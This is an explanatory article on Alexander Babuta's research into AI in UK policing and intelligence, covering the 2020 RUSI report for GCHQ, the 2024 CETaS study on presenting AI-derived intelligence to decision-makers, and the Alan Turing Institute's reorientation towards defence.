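# Alexander Babuta on AI and UK national security

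## Babuta's career and the institutions he worked for

Alexander Babuta is a British researcher who studies how police forces and intelligence agencies use data and artificial intelligence, and what rules should govern that use. At the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, he led a 2020 study of AI for GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. He later directed the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a policy research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI and data science. There he co-wrote a 2024 report on how to present AI-derived intelligence to the people who act on it. Both projects had backing from the agencies whose methods they examined.

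Babuta came to the subject from criminology. He took a bachelor's degree in linguistics and then a master's in crime science, both at University College London, and wrote his master's dissertation on data science methods for assessing the risk to missing children. According to the think tank RUSI's biography, *Alexander Babuta*, he was a research fellow there, working on national security, intelligence policy and digital policing while studying for a doctorate on data-driven assessment of violence risk. He also sat on a data ethics committee in Essex. In February 2021 he left RUSI to become AI Futures Lead at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body that advised ministers on data and AI, before moving to the Alan Turing Institute.

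The available sources don't establish what post Babuta holds in late 2026, or whether he is still at the Turing. His last confirmed title with a date is director of CETaS, which the government used when it quoted him in a news story on 23 April 2024, *AI will be key to future national security decision making*. An undated author profile at a journal, Internet Policy Review's *Alexander Babuta*, gives a broader title, Director of National Security and Policy at the Turing. The speaker page for a February 2026 intelligence conference, DGI's *Alexander Babuta*, gives a more junior one, Theme Lead for National Security and Technology Policy. The organisers probably reused old text, since the page describes him as a doctoral student and the government was already calling him Dr Babuta in 2024. By 2026 the Turing's defence and national security work had co-directors, one of whom, according to London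 Tech Week's *Tom Jeffery*, came to the institute after a long career in government.

### The police algorithm papers

Babuta wrote about police before he wrote about spies. In the late 2010s, several forces in England and Wales were trying out predictive software. Some tools mapped where crime was likely to happen next, and others scored individuals. Durham Constabulary, for instance, had a system that sorted people under arrest by their likelihood of reoffending within two years, to help custody officers decide whom to offer an alternative to prosecution.

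Babuta and the legal scholar Marion Oswald examined these tools in two RUSI papers for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which he later joined. The first, *Data Analytics and Algorithmic Bias in Policing* (2019), dealt with how these systems become unfair. If officers stop young black men more often than young white men, software trained on the records of those stops will reproduce the pattern. Less obviously, people from disadvantaged backgrounds tend to use public services more, so the authorities hold more information about them, and a model may rate them as riskier partly for that reason. Babuta and Oswald did not think cleaner data would be enough, because fairness also depends on what officers do with the score, how much weight they give it, and what the law lets them decide based on it.

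Their second paper, *Data Analytics and Algorithms in Policing in England and Wales* (February 2020), found that forces were developing tools separately, without clear national guidance on how to test or scrutinise them, and that there was little evidence about how well the tools worked. It recommended a national policy framework under which forces would assess each project's legal and ethical risks, and its likely benefit, at the outset.

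An intelligence agency that scores people from incomplete data faces much the same difficulty as a custody sergeant, though the stakes and the law are different. A forecast that holds up across a large group may be a poor guide to any one person in it. Babuta returned to this problem in the GCHQ study, along with the question of who checks a tool before anyone relies on it.

### How intelligence reaches ministers

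Textbooks describe intelligence work as a cycle. Ministers and senior officials decide what they need to know. Agencies collect information, specialists process and analyse it, and the results go back to the people who asked, who usually then have more questions. In practice the stages overlap, but the cycle shows where each of the British bodies fits.

GCHQ mainly collects intelligence. It intercepts communications and other electronic signals, and its staff decrypt, translate and sift the material before writing reports on it. Its National Cyber Security Centre helps protect British networks. MI6 gathers intelligence from human sources abroad, and MI5 investigates threats inside the UK. A report from any one of these agencies usually describes what a particular source or set of intercepts contained, without assessing the wider situation.

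Forming that view is called assessment. It is the job of the Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO), part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The JIO's analysts use secret reporting, diplomatic cables and public information to judge what is happening and what is likely to happen next. On the most important subjects, a group of senior officials called the Joint Intelligence Committee agrees the assessment before it goes to ministers. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) is a small office that sets analytical standards and training for this work across government. One of its concerns is that an analyst who writes that something is "likely" and a minister who reads it should have roughly the same odds in mind.

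Suppose GCHQ intercepts messages suggesting an army is moving fuel towards a border. Its report covers the messages and how reliable they seem. A JIO analyst compares the report with satellite images, an embassy's account of the mood in the capital and the same army's exercises in earlier years, and concludes an attack is unlikely this month. The minister may see only the conclusion and a few lines of reasoning. Suppose also that software picked those messages out of several million and ranked them above others that nobody read. Any errors the software made are then part of the basis for what the minister reads, and the people who could explain them are two organisations away.

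Babuta's two main reports cover different parts of this chain. The 2020 study, done for GCHQ alone, examined the agencies' own use of AI. GCHQ and the JIO jointly commissioned the 2024 study, which followed AI-derived material through to the decision-maker.

### CETaS and its government partners

The Turing launched CETaS in June 2022 to inform security policy with research on new technologies. Paul Killworth, then the government's deputy chief scientific adviser for national security, welcomed it as "an innovative approach", according to techUK's *The Alan Turing Institute launches the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security* (2022). Two publications came out alongside the launch, one on disinformation in Russia's war against Ukraine and the other, written with RUSI, on open source intelligence, which analysts draw from publicly available information.

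The Alan Turing Institute described the centre's work in similar terms four years later, when it advertised for a CETaS research associate in the summer of 2026. It listed three activities: advising the national security community on effective and responsible use of AI, assessing threats and opportunities abroad, and shaping policy, for example through studies of public attitudes or advice on changes to the law. The team includes former policymakers and practitioners as well as researchers and technologists. Many of its publications are by Babuta's colleagues rather than by him. In *CETaS Outlook*, for instance, Stockwell, Lloyd and Janjeva (2026) set out the technology trends that the team expected to matter that year, drawing on its quarterly meetings with partners in government and industry.

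The government calls CETaS independent, which is true in the sense that its researchers are not civil servants, but the two have close ties. Government bodies commission some of its research. The associate in that 2026 advertisement had to be eligible for security clearance, and the institute warned that before making an offer it might send a candidate's name, address and date of birth to the government's "Defence and Security Partners" for a check. For many jobs in the wider defence programme, those partners' security restrictions can limit who may be hired based on nationality, place of birth or foreign connections.

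The reason for all this is that nobody can study how intelligence analysts use software without talking to them, and the agencies won't open up to people they haven't vetted. This access probably makes CETaS's advice more practical than an outsider's would be, but it also gives the agencies a say in who studies them. Readers should keep that in mind when a CETaS report broadly favours something its sponsors already wanted to do.

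### The Turing's turn to defence

The Alan Turing Institute, which houses CETaS, has changed since Babuta's last confirmed title there. The government founded it in 2015 as the national centre for data science, and its remit expanded to include AI two years later. It is a charity with universities among its members, but it depends heavily on public money, including a £100 million grant in 2024. Its 2023 strategy focused on health, the environment and national security. By the end of 2024, it had opened a redundancy consultation affecting about 140 of its 440 employees, and 93 staff had written to the board to say they had no confidence in the executive leadership.

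In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr, to demand a change of direction. He wrote that the institute's "non-defence activity would need to be reoriented to support this renewed focus", according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. He wanted research that neither companies nor single universities would take on. A government minister, Baroness Lloyd, later told Parliament that the letter proposed shifting the focus to national security, defence and "sovereign capability", according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). That was a mild description, since Claridge (2025) reports in *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* that Kyle had also suggested an overhaul of the leadership and made future funding depend on delivery of his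 vision.

In August 2025 a whistleblowing complaint to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, accused the Turing's leaders of misusing public funds, creating a toxic workplace and failing in the charity's mission. On 4 September the chief executive, Jean Innes, announced that she would step down. She said the reorganisation she had overseen was nearly complete and it was "the right time for new leadership", according to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025). The commission closed the case in March 2026 with formal advice to the trustees and no statutory inquiry.

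The new programme followed on 28 October. It put defence and national security first but also covered health and the environment, and one of its aims was to protect energy, transport and utilities from cyber-attack, according to National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute announces new programme to defend UK against cyber-attacks*. To make room, the institute had cut or completed 78 research projects. It kept some civilian work, including computer models of patients' hearts for the health service and a weather prediction system. It also brought in Blythe Crawford, a former RAF air commodore who had commanded the Air & Space Warfare Centre. He was to advise the board on how the institute could best support the government's AI ambitions in defence and intelligence, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute appoints RAF officer amid defence rebrand* (2025).

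Critics objected to the new remit on two grounds. Harin Sellahewa, a professor of computing at the University of Buckingham, thought it was too small for a national institute. He warned in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that the Alan Turing Institute CEO* that it might shut out many academics, and he doubted that it would let the Turing have a lasting effect on the world's most pressing problems. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, objected to using defence work as "cover for broader institutional failure", though not to defence work itself. He also said in Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) that the country needed a body able to give dispassionate advice on the ethical use of AI, and that it would be hard to rebuild one later.

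The institute replied that it was responding to a national need, and that high-impact work on health and the environment would continue where it suited the government's priorities and private funders' interests. The science ministry said more bluntly that the Turing is independent but relies heavily on public money, so ministers may fairly have some input on its future. That is a reasonable position for a funder, but it does not fully answer Clement-Jones's point, because an adviser on regulation is most useful when it can tell ministers things they have not asked to hear. After Innes resigned, leaders at a staff meeting allegedly said that "digital society and policy" held no interest for ministers. If so, CETaS was in an odd position, because it was a policy research centre working in the one policy field that was in favour.

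The appointments of 2026 pointed the same way. In February the institute named George Williamson as its next chief executive, to start in May. He was then head of HM Government Communications Centre, which builds technology for the national security agencies. Gurr stepped down as chair in April to run the competition regulator. By October Williamson was publicly arguing that the UK needs its own AI because a foreign supplier could cut off the systems it now depends on (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*). That month the institute advertised for a senior scientist in "sovereign language modelling", at a salary of up to £115,000 (The Alan Turing Institute, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*). Health seems to have become a lower priority. The institute's 2026 description of itself covers defence, national security, critical infrastructure and the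 environment, but not health (London Tech Week, *The Alan Turing Institute*).

The signs that the reorganisation has worked are better than they were. In April 2026 a review for UK Research and Innovation, the institute's main public funder, found it underperforming on strategy and value for money. By the end of November a midterm review had found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026).

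## The 2020 report for GCHQ on AI in the intelligence agencies

While Babuta was at RUSI, GCHQ commissioned the think tank to study how the British intelligence agencies could use AI. Babuta led the work with Marion Oswald, his co-author on the police papers, and Ardi Janjeva, a RUSI research analyst. They concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (2020) that AI could help analysts sort far more data than they can read, but that the agencies should not try to predict what individuals will do.

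### The evidence and its limits

The authors consulted people in the agencies, other government departments, the police, the armed forces, companies, universities and civil society groups, and reviewed published research. Most of their material came from confidential interviews and focus groups within the national security community. They don't name the people they spoke to or say how many there were, and warn that they cannot always give a source for a finding. They also removed or reworded some sensitive content "in consultation with project partners".

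Readers therefore can't tell what the authors took out, or whether a finding reflects one official's opinion or a view shared by all the agencies. The partners presumably included GCHQ, which had paid for the work. The authors said that the research and analysis were their own and that the edits in no way influenced their findings or conclusions. That may well be true, but only someone who has seen the unedited version could confirm it.

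The case against predicting individuals is the report's most sceptical conclusion and its best documented, resting on published research. The legal analysis rests on statutes and court cases. The case for using AI is harder to check because it depends more on interviews and on examples from business. Two of the companies that the authors quote in its favour, Darktrace and Palantir, sell the kind of software in question.

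Babuta was sympathetic to GCHQ's aims before the study came out. In a 2019 RUSI commentary, *A New Generation of Intelligence*, he wrote of an "obligation to innovate", because an agency that refused better tools might be failing in its duty to protect the public. He also thought AI could reduce intrusion by leaving analysts less personal data to read. A year later, he and his co-authors treated the claim about intrusion as one side of an argument.

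### Three uses for AI

The authors expected the quickest gains in office work, such as personnel management, logistics and accounts. They also suggested using AI to help oversee the agencies. For instance, software could search activity logs for signs that staff had misused a database, which would give inspectors more time for harder questions.

Cyber attacks move faster than people can respond. Traditional antivirus software compares files with a list of known threats, but a system that has learned what normal traffic looks like may catch an attack nobody has seen before. Similar methods could expose employees misusing their access, or use mouse movements to confirm that the person at a computer is the one who logged in.

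Babuta and colleagues recommended "augmented intelligence" for three kinds of intelligence analysis. In this approach, software gathers and flags information, and a human analyst makes the judgement.

Language and audiovisual processing software takes over some of analysts' listening and viewing. It can transcribe and translate intercepted calls, recognise one speaker across many recordings, or find a face in hours of video. It can also spare analysts from viewing images of violence or sexual abuse. Babuta and his co-authors cited OpenAI's GPT-2, a model from 2019, as an example of rapid progress in language processing, so much of what they described as promising is now routine.

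Triage deals with bulk data, the large datasets that agencies hold mostly about people of no intelligence interest. According to a 2016 official review summarised in the report, GCHQ first chose which communications links to tap for bulk interception. Filters then discarded the traffic least likely to be useful. Analysts searched the rest for a known target or a combination of criteria, and decided which results to open. AI could improve the filters and find connections between datasets that a person would miss.

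Behavioural analytics applies algorithms to data about individuals to draw conclusions about them or forecast what they will do. An agency might use it to look for a disloyal employee, a potential informant or a future terrorist. After the 2017 attacks in London and Manchester, MI5 and the police called for a "step change" in their use of data. Lord Anderson, the lawyer who reviewed their progress in 2019, concluded that behavioural analytics was "here to stay" and might uncover suspects nobody had noticed.

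The authors added that the agencies would need AI to counter hostile uses of it, which they sorted into digital, political and physical threats.

### The case against predicting terrorists

The authors acknowledged that studies since the 1950s have usually found statistical forecasts more accurate than unstructured human judgement. But success rates for a group can be misleading about individuals, as with the police tools, and assessments of violence risk work better when they include some professional judgement. The authors also cited a large collaborative study in which researchers used machine learning and rich data to predict how people's lives would turn out. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model.

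Terrorism is even harder to predict because attacks are rare, which leaves a model few past cases to learn from. Attackers have also differed widely in their backgrounds, behaviour, motives and triggers, so no consistent profile exists. The report quoted John Monahan, an expert on violence risk, who found that research had largely failed to identify valid risk factors for terrorism and argued that individual assessment was impossible without them. A statistical model may also discard context that explains someone's conduct, such as the fact that a person buying a large amount of fertiliser has just taken over a farm.

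Because plotters are rare, even accurate software can also flag far more innocent people than plotters. The 2020 report contains no calculation of this, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose software screens 50 million people, of whom 500 are plotting an attack. It detects 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It would flag 495 plotters and 499,995 innocent people. Investigators would have about half a million people to look into, and only about one in a thousand would be a plotter. For even half the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

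The result is very different for people whom MI5 already suspects. If 20,000 people were under suspicion and 200 of them were plotting, the same software would flag 198 plotters and 198 others. The rarity of plotters is therefore a strong argument against screening the whole population but a weaker one against scoring known suspects. Lord Anderson thought signs such as personal frustrations might be useful for scoring these suspects. The report's best argument against doing so is the lack of valid risk factors, because without them nobody could build software anywhere near that accurate.

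Babuta and colleagues concluded that predicting individual behaviour was "neither feasible nor desirable", although their summary more cautiously calls such systems "likely to be of limited value". Their alternative was software that flags significant facts about a person, but this still involves some prediction, because the software must have learned from somewhere what counts as significant. They partly recognised this, and warned that a system might screen out important details because similar details had not mattered in past cases. Still, an analyst who sees the underlying facts can disagree with the software more easily than one who sees only a score.

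### Whether machines intrude less than people

If software scans a million private messages and shows an analyst ten of them, it is not obvious whether the agency has intruded on everyone whose messages were scanned or only on the people whose messages the analyst saw.

One view is that the ten matter most. People read less private material, and better targeting spares more bystanders. The British government took a similar view in 2019, when the civil liberties group Liberty challenged its bulk powers in court. The government accepted that collecting and keeping data interferes with privacy, but denied that there is any "meaningful" intrusion until someone selects the data for examination.

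Liberty called that position "dangerous and artificial". Its side argued that the intrusion comes from collecting, storing and processing the data, whether a person or a machine does it, and that the European Court of Human Rights has long held that the right to privacy applies even without human involvement. The researcher Ronja Kniep went further, arguing that algorithmic analysis must be more intrusive than a simple keyword search. AI also lets agencies process material they previously lacked the time or means to examine. If the software makes a mistake, the agency may take action against the wrong person.

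Babuta and colleagues did not choose between these views, but they advised against assuming that automated analysis is less intrusive. They also warned that several systems feeding one another could intrude far more than any one of them alone.

Oswald and Janjeva later returned to the question at CETaS, with the computer scientist Muffy Calder but without Babuta. In *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) drew on 14 participants from government, law enforcement and legal practice, and still found the question open. They discussed a 2020 case about facial recognition in South Wales, in which the Court of Appeal held that the effect on one passer-by was negligible and did not become greater because the cameras had scanned many others. Critics of that reasoning argue that facial recognition puts whole groups under surveillance, and that small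 intrusions can add up.

The effect on intrusion depends largely on what an agency does with the time it saves. Intrusion probably falls if the agency runs the same searches as before and its staff read less, but it probably rises if searching becomes so easy that the agency investigates ten times as many people. In a later statement on AI, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO, 2025), which approves and inspects the use of surveillance powers, gave priority to understanding how the technology may increase the number of people whom authorities can investigate.

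### Applying the proportionality test

Human rights law requires an intrusion to be proportionate, meaning its aim must justify it and it must go no further than needed. The UK Supreme Court set out a four-stage test for this in 2013, in a case that Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, brought against the Treasury. Babuta and colleagues thought the agencies could apply the test to new uses of AI. They gave no worked example, but a hypothetical case would be GCHQ wanting to run new triage software over messages it collected a year ago.

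1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right? Preventing a terrorist attack clearly is. A general wish to get more out of old data probably isn't.
2. Does the measure have a rational connection to the aim? GCHQ would need evidence that the software really finds relevant messages, so technical testing becomes part of the legal case.
3. Could a less intrusive measure work without unacceptably compromising the aim? A keyword search, or a smaller set of messages, might be enough.
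4. Considering all this and the severity of the consequences, does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual and the community? The answer depends on how many uninvolved people's messages the software processes, how often it is wrong, and what happens to the people it flags.

The original warrant doesn't settle these questions, because the approval process concentrates on collection and the software may not have existed at the time. A program that combines a year of call records with travel data and maps everyone's relationships reveals far more than a person looking up one number. IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts, had already observed in 2018 that the intrusion from holding data "is not a fixed impact". Babuta and his co-authors therefore wanted agencies to reassess necessity and proportionality whenever they apply AI to data they already have.

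GCHQ did have a check at this stage, which required its analysts to record why each search of bulk data was necessary and proportionate. IPCO found that these records met the required standard. But the check starts with an analyst's search, so it fits poorly with software that sorts a whole dataset before anyone searches it. The surveillance expert Eric Kind had told MPs in 2016 that this "intermediary stage" might need its own safeguards.

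People applying the test can still disagree. Janjeva and colleagues note that Lord Reed and Lord Sumption disagreed on the last two stages in the Bank Mellat case itself. The test's advantage is that it makes an agency give its reasons in an order that an inspector can follow and challenge.

Deleting data may not end the intrusion either. Attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from a finished model, or work out whether a particular person's record was in it. Legal scholars disagree about whether such a model counts as personal data. If it does, GCHQ could delete a set of messages and still hold personal data from them in the model. The report considered such attacks less likely against models that the agencies keep on secure systems.

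### Proposals for guidance and oversight

Babuta and his co-authors listed 19 examples of ethical guidance on AI from governments, companies and international bodies, but found little practical instruction in them for intelligence officers. They feared that without clear rules, officers would have to decide for themselves what was ethical. They wanted guidance written for national security, with standard steps for assessing each tool's risks at the outset and testing it where staff would use it. They suggested starting from Algocare, a framework for police algorithms that Oswald had helped to develop.

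The report recommended adapting the existing oversight system rather than creating a new regulator, arguing that too many layers of oversight could stifle innovation. IPCO would need enough money and technical expertise, and could bring in outside experts for confidential discussions. The report also recommended that the agencies listen to civil society groups. These recommendations were timely, since IPCO had reprimanded MI5 in 2019 for "unlawful" handling of personal data, although it later praised the agency's response.

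These proposals are modest. The authors rejected the prediction of individual behaviour but did not propose banning it, and they did not ask the agencies to publish a list of the kinds of AI they use. Their safeguards depend mostly on internal processes and on inspectors with access to information the public can't see.

### What changed after 2020

GCHQ set out its own position in a 2021 paper on AI ethics, *Pioneering a New National Security*. It adopted augmented intelligence as its model and said it had taken the RUSI findings into account. It said it assessed necessity and proportionality both when it used operational data to train or test software and when it applied software to such data, and that IPCO could audit these assessments. It promised a code of practice for developers, training for all staff and a procedure for escalating difficult cases.

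GCHQ and the RUSI authors agreed less about prediction than they appeared to. GCHQ shared the concerns about forecasting individual behaviour, but because the software was "not yet sophisticated enough" to make independent decisions. The RUSI authors mainly objected that terrorism offers too few cases and no reliable pattern, which better software would not necessarily fix. GCHQ also expected AI to learn "valuable behavioural indicators", so its position still allowed for extensive behavioural analytics. GCHQ's paper is a statement of intentions, so it is weak evidence of what analysts actually do.

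Parliament amended the surveillance law in 2024 to let agencies seek approval for whole categories of bulk datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. Draft government guidance suggested that using a dataset to build and test machine learning models might help it qualify. In IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, agreed that the intended use mattered but cautioned that some models might indicate a higher expectation of privacy. None of the changes he describes is a safeguard specific to AI, which Babuta had noted was missing from the law in 2019.

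Oversight has changed more. IPCO has defined which AI systems fall within its remit, including AI features in commonly used software, and its inspectors now use that definition. In April 2025 the Technology Advisory Panel published its *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid*, a set of questions covering a model from its conception to the use of its results. They include what harm false alarms would do and whether one model's output feeds another without human intervention. The aid builds on the 2023 CETaS framework, and Calder, who co-wrote that framework, chairs the panel, so ideas from the 2020 study reached the oversight body partly through the same small group of people. The aid does not replace the legal test and is not IPCO policy. In July 2026 it was still the latest advice listed on IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* page.

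The report's request for proper resources has fared worse. The government cut IPCO's funding by about 4% for 2025/26, to £15.31 million, while demand for its work was rising. IPCO warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections, and called for longer-term reform of "a complex patchwork of legislation".

### The forecast about general AI

Babuta and colleagues presented it as the accepted view that general AI, a machine with the reasoning and adaptability of a human brain, was "many decades away", if achievable at all. By late 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought it more likely than not that "Minimal AGI", a basic form of artificial general intelligence, would arrive before 2028. Minimal AGI may be a less demanding standard than general AI as they described it, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of decades.

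A more capable machine would have no more past attacks to learn from, so the case against predicting terrorists does not depend on the old forecast. But such a machine might weigh a suspect's circumstances much as an analyst does, which would weaken the objection about lost context. More capable AI is a bigger problem for the advice on oversight. The authors wanted policymakers to treat AI as "an incremental development of existing capabilities", and they relied on an analyst who could judge the software's work. That becomes harder to guarantee as the software becomes more capable than the analyst.

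## The 2024 report on presenting AI-derived intelligence to decision-makers

Babuta's second main report, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), turned from the analysts to the people who read their work. He wrote it with three co-authors. GCHQ and the JIO wanted to know when and how ministers and senior officials should be told that an assessment draws on AI. The report answered that this depends on how much of the assessment's conclusion rests on AI.

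If AI only helped to corroborate a source, mentioning it may confuse readers more than it helps them. If a mistake by the software would invalidate the whole assessment, readers should know that AI was used. The report left the exact threshold for PHIA to set. It used the term "AI-enriched intelligence" for any insight that comes wholly or partly from machine learning or generative AI, which covers both a program that sorts images and a chatbot that summarises reports.

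The research ran from June 2023 to January 2024. The team reviewed published work and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials worked through an election security scenario and responded to invented outputs from a program that sorts items into categories. The sponsors already believed the agencies needed AI. In their foreword, the director of GCHQ and the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee warned that without it "we risk drowning in data".

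### The lessons of Iraq

British rules on presenting intelligence draw heavily on lessons from the failures that preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Lord Butler's 2004 review found that several of the Joint Intelligence Committee's key judgements did not properly reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them. He wanted assessments to use a wide range of information, state how reliable their sources were and separate fact from speculation, and he wanted a culture that encouraged challenge. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry, which reported in 2016, gave more responsibility to decision-makers, who must debate serious decisions collectively and understand how strong the evidence is.

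The government set up PHIA in response to Butler. PHIA's Common Analytical Standards (2025) require assessments to be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. Its *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes two ways analysts express doubt. A "Probability Yardstick" assigns probability ranges to words, so that "unlikely" means roughly 25–35% and "likely" roughly 55–75%. Analysts separately rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, according to how sound the basis for the judgement is. An analyst may think an attack likely but have low confidence because the evidence comes from one untested source.

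Butler's approach assumes that an analyst can find out how reliable a source is. That is harder with an opaque model, which may combine reliable and unreliable sources in one output without showing what each contributed. A minister could then rely too heavily on weak evidence, as in 2003, even if every analyst had followed the rules.

### Whether refusing AI would break the rules

Hughes and colleagues argued that refusing to use AI could itself breach PHIA's standards, which require assessments to draw on all available and relevant information. Time pressure makes analysts limit their searches to the sources that seem most relevant. If software can find important patterns in the rest, an analyst who refuses to use it leaves out available evidence. One participant warned that this could end in "intelligence failure".

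The argument depends on that "if". The body of the report applies the duty only where someone has demonstrated that AI provides insights that other methods can't, but the executive summary omits this condition. PHIA also tells analysts to consider the quality, credibility and reliability of their information, so an untested program does not meet the standard just because it covers more material. The standard therefore implies a duty to test promising tools and use the ones that work.

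The report also explained how AI can make an assessment less certain. Errors can build up when one model's output feeds another. In an invented case, one program transcribes a call, a second translates it and a third classifies it as threatening or not. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 73% of the time, and the analyst may see only the third program's score. Models also go out of date as the world changes. The report cited a 2022 study in which performance declined over time in 91% of cases. A biased model can also influence which data an agency collects next, and then assign higher confidence scores to its predictions because the new data has the same bias.

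Software can also reinforce people's own biases. One is confirmation bias, which means favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. A system trained on past military assessments may repeat them, and an analyst who gets the expected answer in seconds has little reason to keep looking. Another is anchoring bias, which means giving too much weight to the first thing one hears. If an early AI report predicts an imminent attack, a minister may stay alarmed even after human analysts conclude that the risk is lower.

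People also make these mistakes without AI, and the report did not treat them as a reason to reject the technology. It did oppose basing a strategic decision solely on a complex system that nobody can interpret. Such a system could still help earlier, for instance by pointing analysts towards material worth reading.

### What analysts need before they trust a model

Anna Knack, Richard Carter and Babuta had studied analysts' trust in machine learning for CETaS in 2022. They found that technical explanations of machine learning systems tended to focus on mathematics, according to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*. They recommended different explanations for data scientists, analysts and oversight bodies. They also wanted analysts to help test prototypes, and developers to build the software into the tools analysts already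 use. Knack, the lead author, said the difficulty was giving users the right amount of technical information for an "appropriate level of trust", which means they should sometimes trust a model less.

Participants in the 2024 study suggested that analysts could judge a model partly by its record on earlier cases, and that a language model should have to cite its sources accurately so that analysts could check them. One participant wanted "meaningful bumps in the road", where a person has to stop and question the output. The report also suggested model cards, which are standard records of what data a model learned from, what it is for and where it may fail. But analysts who had to corroborate every output by hand might lose the time that AI had saved them.

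Giving analysts more information about uncertainty may not improve their judgement. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025), from the US government laboratory PNNL, is about how analysts can come to trust large AI models to the right degree. PNNL acknowledged that it was still unclear how analysts use the uncertainty estimates these models produce, or how much the estimates affect their trust.

### How senior officials reacted

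The officials in the exercise examined the AI findings much more closely than decision-makers usually examine other intelligence. They generally trusted AI more to identify an event than to determine its cause. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they wanted other sources to back up the findings. They saw AI findings as a reason to start an investigation or collect more information, but not to take high-stakes action without other evidence.

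Their caution about causes was sensible, because a classification system identifies things that resemble its past examples, and resemblance alone does not show why something happened. But corroboration helps only if the second source is independent. Two reports based on the same intercepted messages could contain the same error.

The officials' technical knowledge varied widely. Those who had some led the conversation, and the others were left out of parts of it. One official, who admitted knowing very little about AI, said "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". This is a problem for Chilcot's principle of collective decision-making, because people can do little to challenge evidence they don't understand.

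Sixteen people in one exercise are too few to show how decision-makers in general would behave. They also knew researchers were watching, which the report acknowledges may have changed their behaviour. The report describes no second group that received the same findings from a human source, so it is hard to say how much of the caution was a response to AI. The invented system was a classifier, and officials might react differently to a chatbot's fluent summary.

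### From error rates to a plain judgement

Hughes and colleagues proposed simplifying the technical information at each stage between the software and the minister. The analyst would reduce detailed information about the model's errors and the origin of its data to how accurate the model is and how consistent it has been. The analyst would then combine these into one "statistical confidence" rating, which would help determine the wording of the probability and confidence statements. The minister would see a plain judgement but could ask for more detail.

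In an invented example, software has searched satellite photographs for fuel tankers near a border, and a JIO analyst has used the results.

- **What every reader sees:** "The army is likely to be preparing an attack. We have moderate confidence in this judgement. AI helped to identify fuel movements, and embassy reporting supports its findings."
- **What a reader who asks for more sees:** The software found tankers at two sites. An analyst confirmed one of them by eye, but cloud obscured the other. The software's results have been consistent over the past year.
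- **What the technical annex contains:** In a test on 1,000 photographs, of which 200 showed tankers, the software found 160 of the 200 and wrongly flagged 20 other photographs. It missed 20% of the tankers, and 11% of its flags were wrong.

Even the annex could mislead a reader, because false alarms can outnumber correct flags when the target is rare, as in the example of screening for plotters. A fifth of the test photographs showed tankers. If only one in a hundred did in real use, about three-quarters of the software's flags would be wrong. A single accuracy rating would not show this, and a minister without statistical training would probably not know to ask about it.

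The opinion piece *After the Intelligence Cycle*, published in The Cipher Brief, argues for giving readers calibrated numerical probabilities instead of words. PHIA avoids numbers because they can make a judgement look too precise, and because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data. The second reason is weaker when the evidence comes from a model, but the model's figures may not answer the minister's question. For example, they may be about tankers in photographs when the minister wants to know what an army intends to do.

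### The six recommendations

The report recommended that PHIA issue standard wording for AI's limitations and a threshold for mentioning AI, and that assessments present technical detail in layers. It also recommended that the UK Intelligence Assessment Academy find out what analysts need to learn about AI, and that decision-makers and their staff get basic briefings on how AI works and how the agencies test it.

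The fifth recommendation was for short, optional expert briefings immediately before high-stakes meetings where a decision depends on AI. The report cited the pandemic as a warning, because the Covid-19 Inquiry had heard that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, struggled to understand key terms and statistics. It suggested that the briefings might eventually become unnecessary as decision-makers got used to AI. That seems optimistic, because people can become comfortable with a tool without learning when it fails. Because the briefings would be optional, the officials who most need them may also skip them.

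The last proposal, for formal accreditation, would take the most work. In 2024 the government had no agreed minimum technical standards for its AI systems. A central programme would check each system used in intelligence analysis for robustness, security and transparency, and require a record of its biases. Each organisation would then decide whether a system suited a specific problem, and the programme would accredit the organisation's process for deciding this. This division makes sense because software that recognises tankers in a desert may fail in snow. Accreditation would have reassured the officials in the exercise, though it might discourage the kind of challenge Butler wanted.

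The study did not examine attacks on AI systems or tampering with them. This omission is serious for intelligence work, because an army that knows how the software recognises tankers can disguise them, even if the software does well in ordinary tests. The study also left out intelligence from allies and the use of AI to justify warrants.

### What the government had adopted by 2026

When the report came out, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, promised to "carefully consider" its findings, according to *AI will be key to future national security decision making*. In the same piece, Babuta called AI "a critical tool" but said decision-makers must hear about the new kinds of uncertainty it introduces. Dowden's party lost office less than three months later, and the government does not appear to have published a list of the recommendations it accepted.

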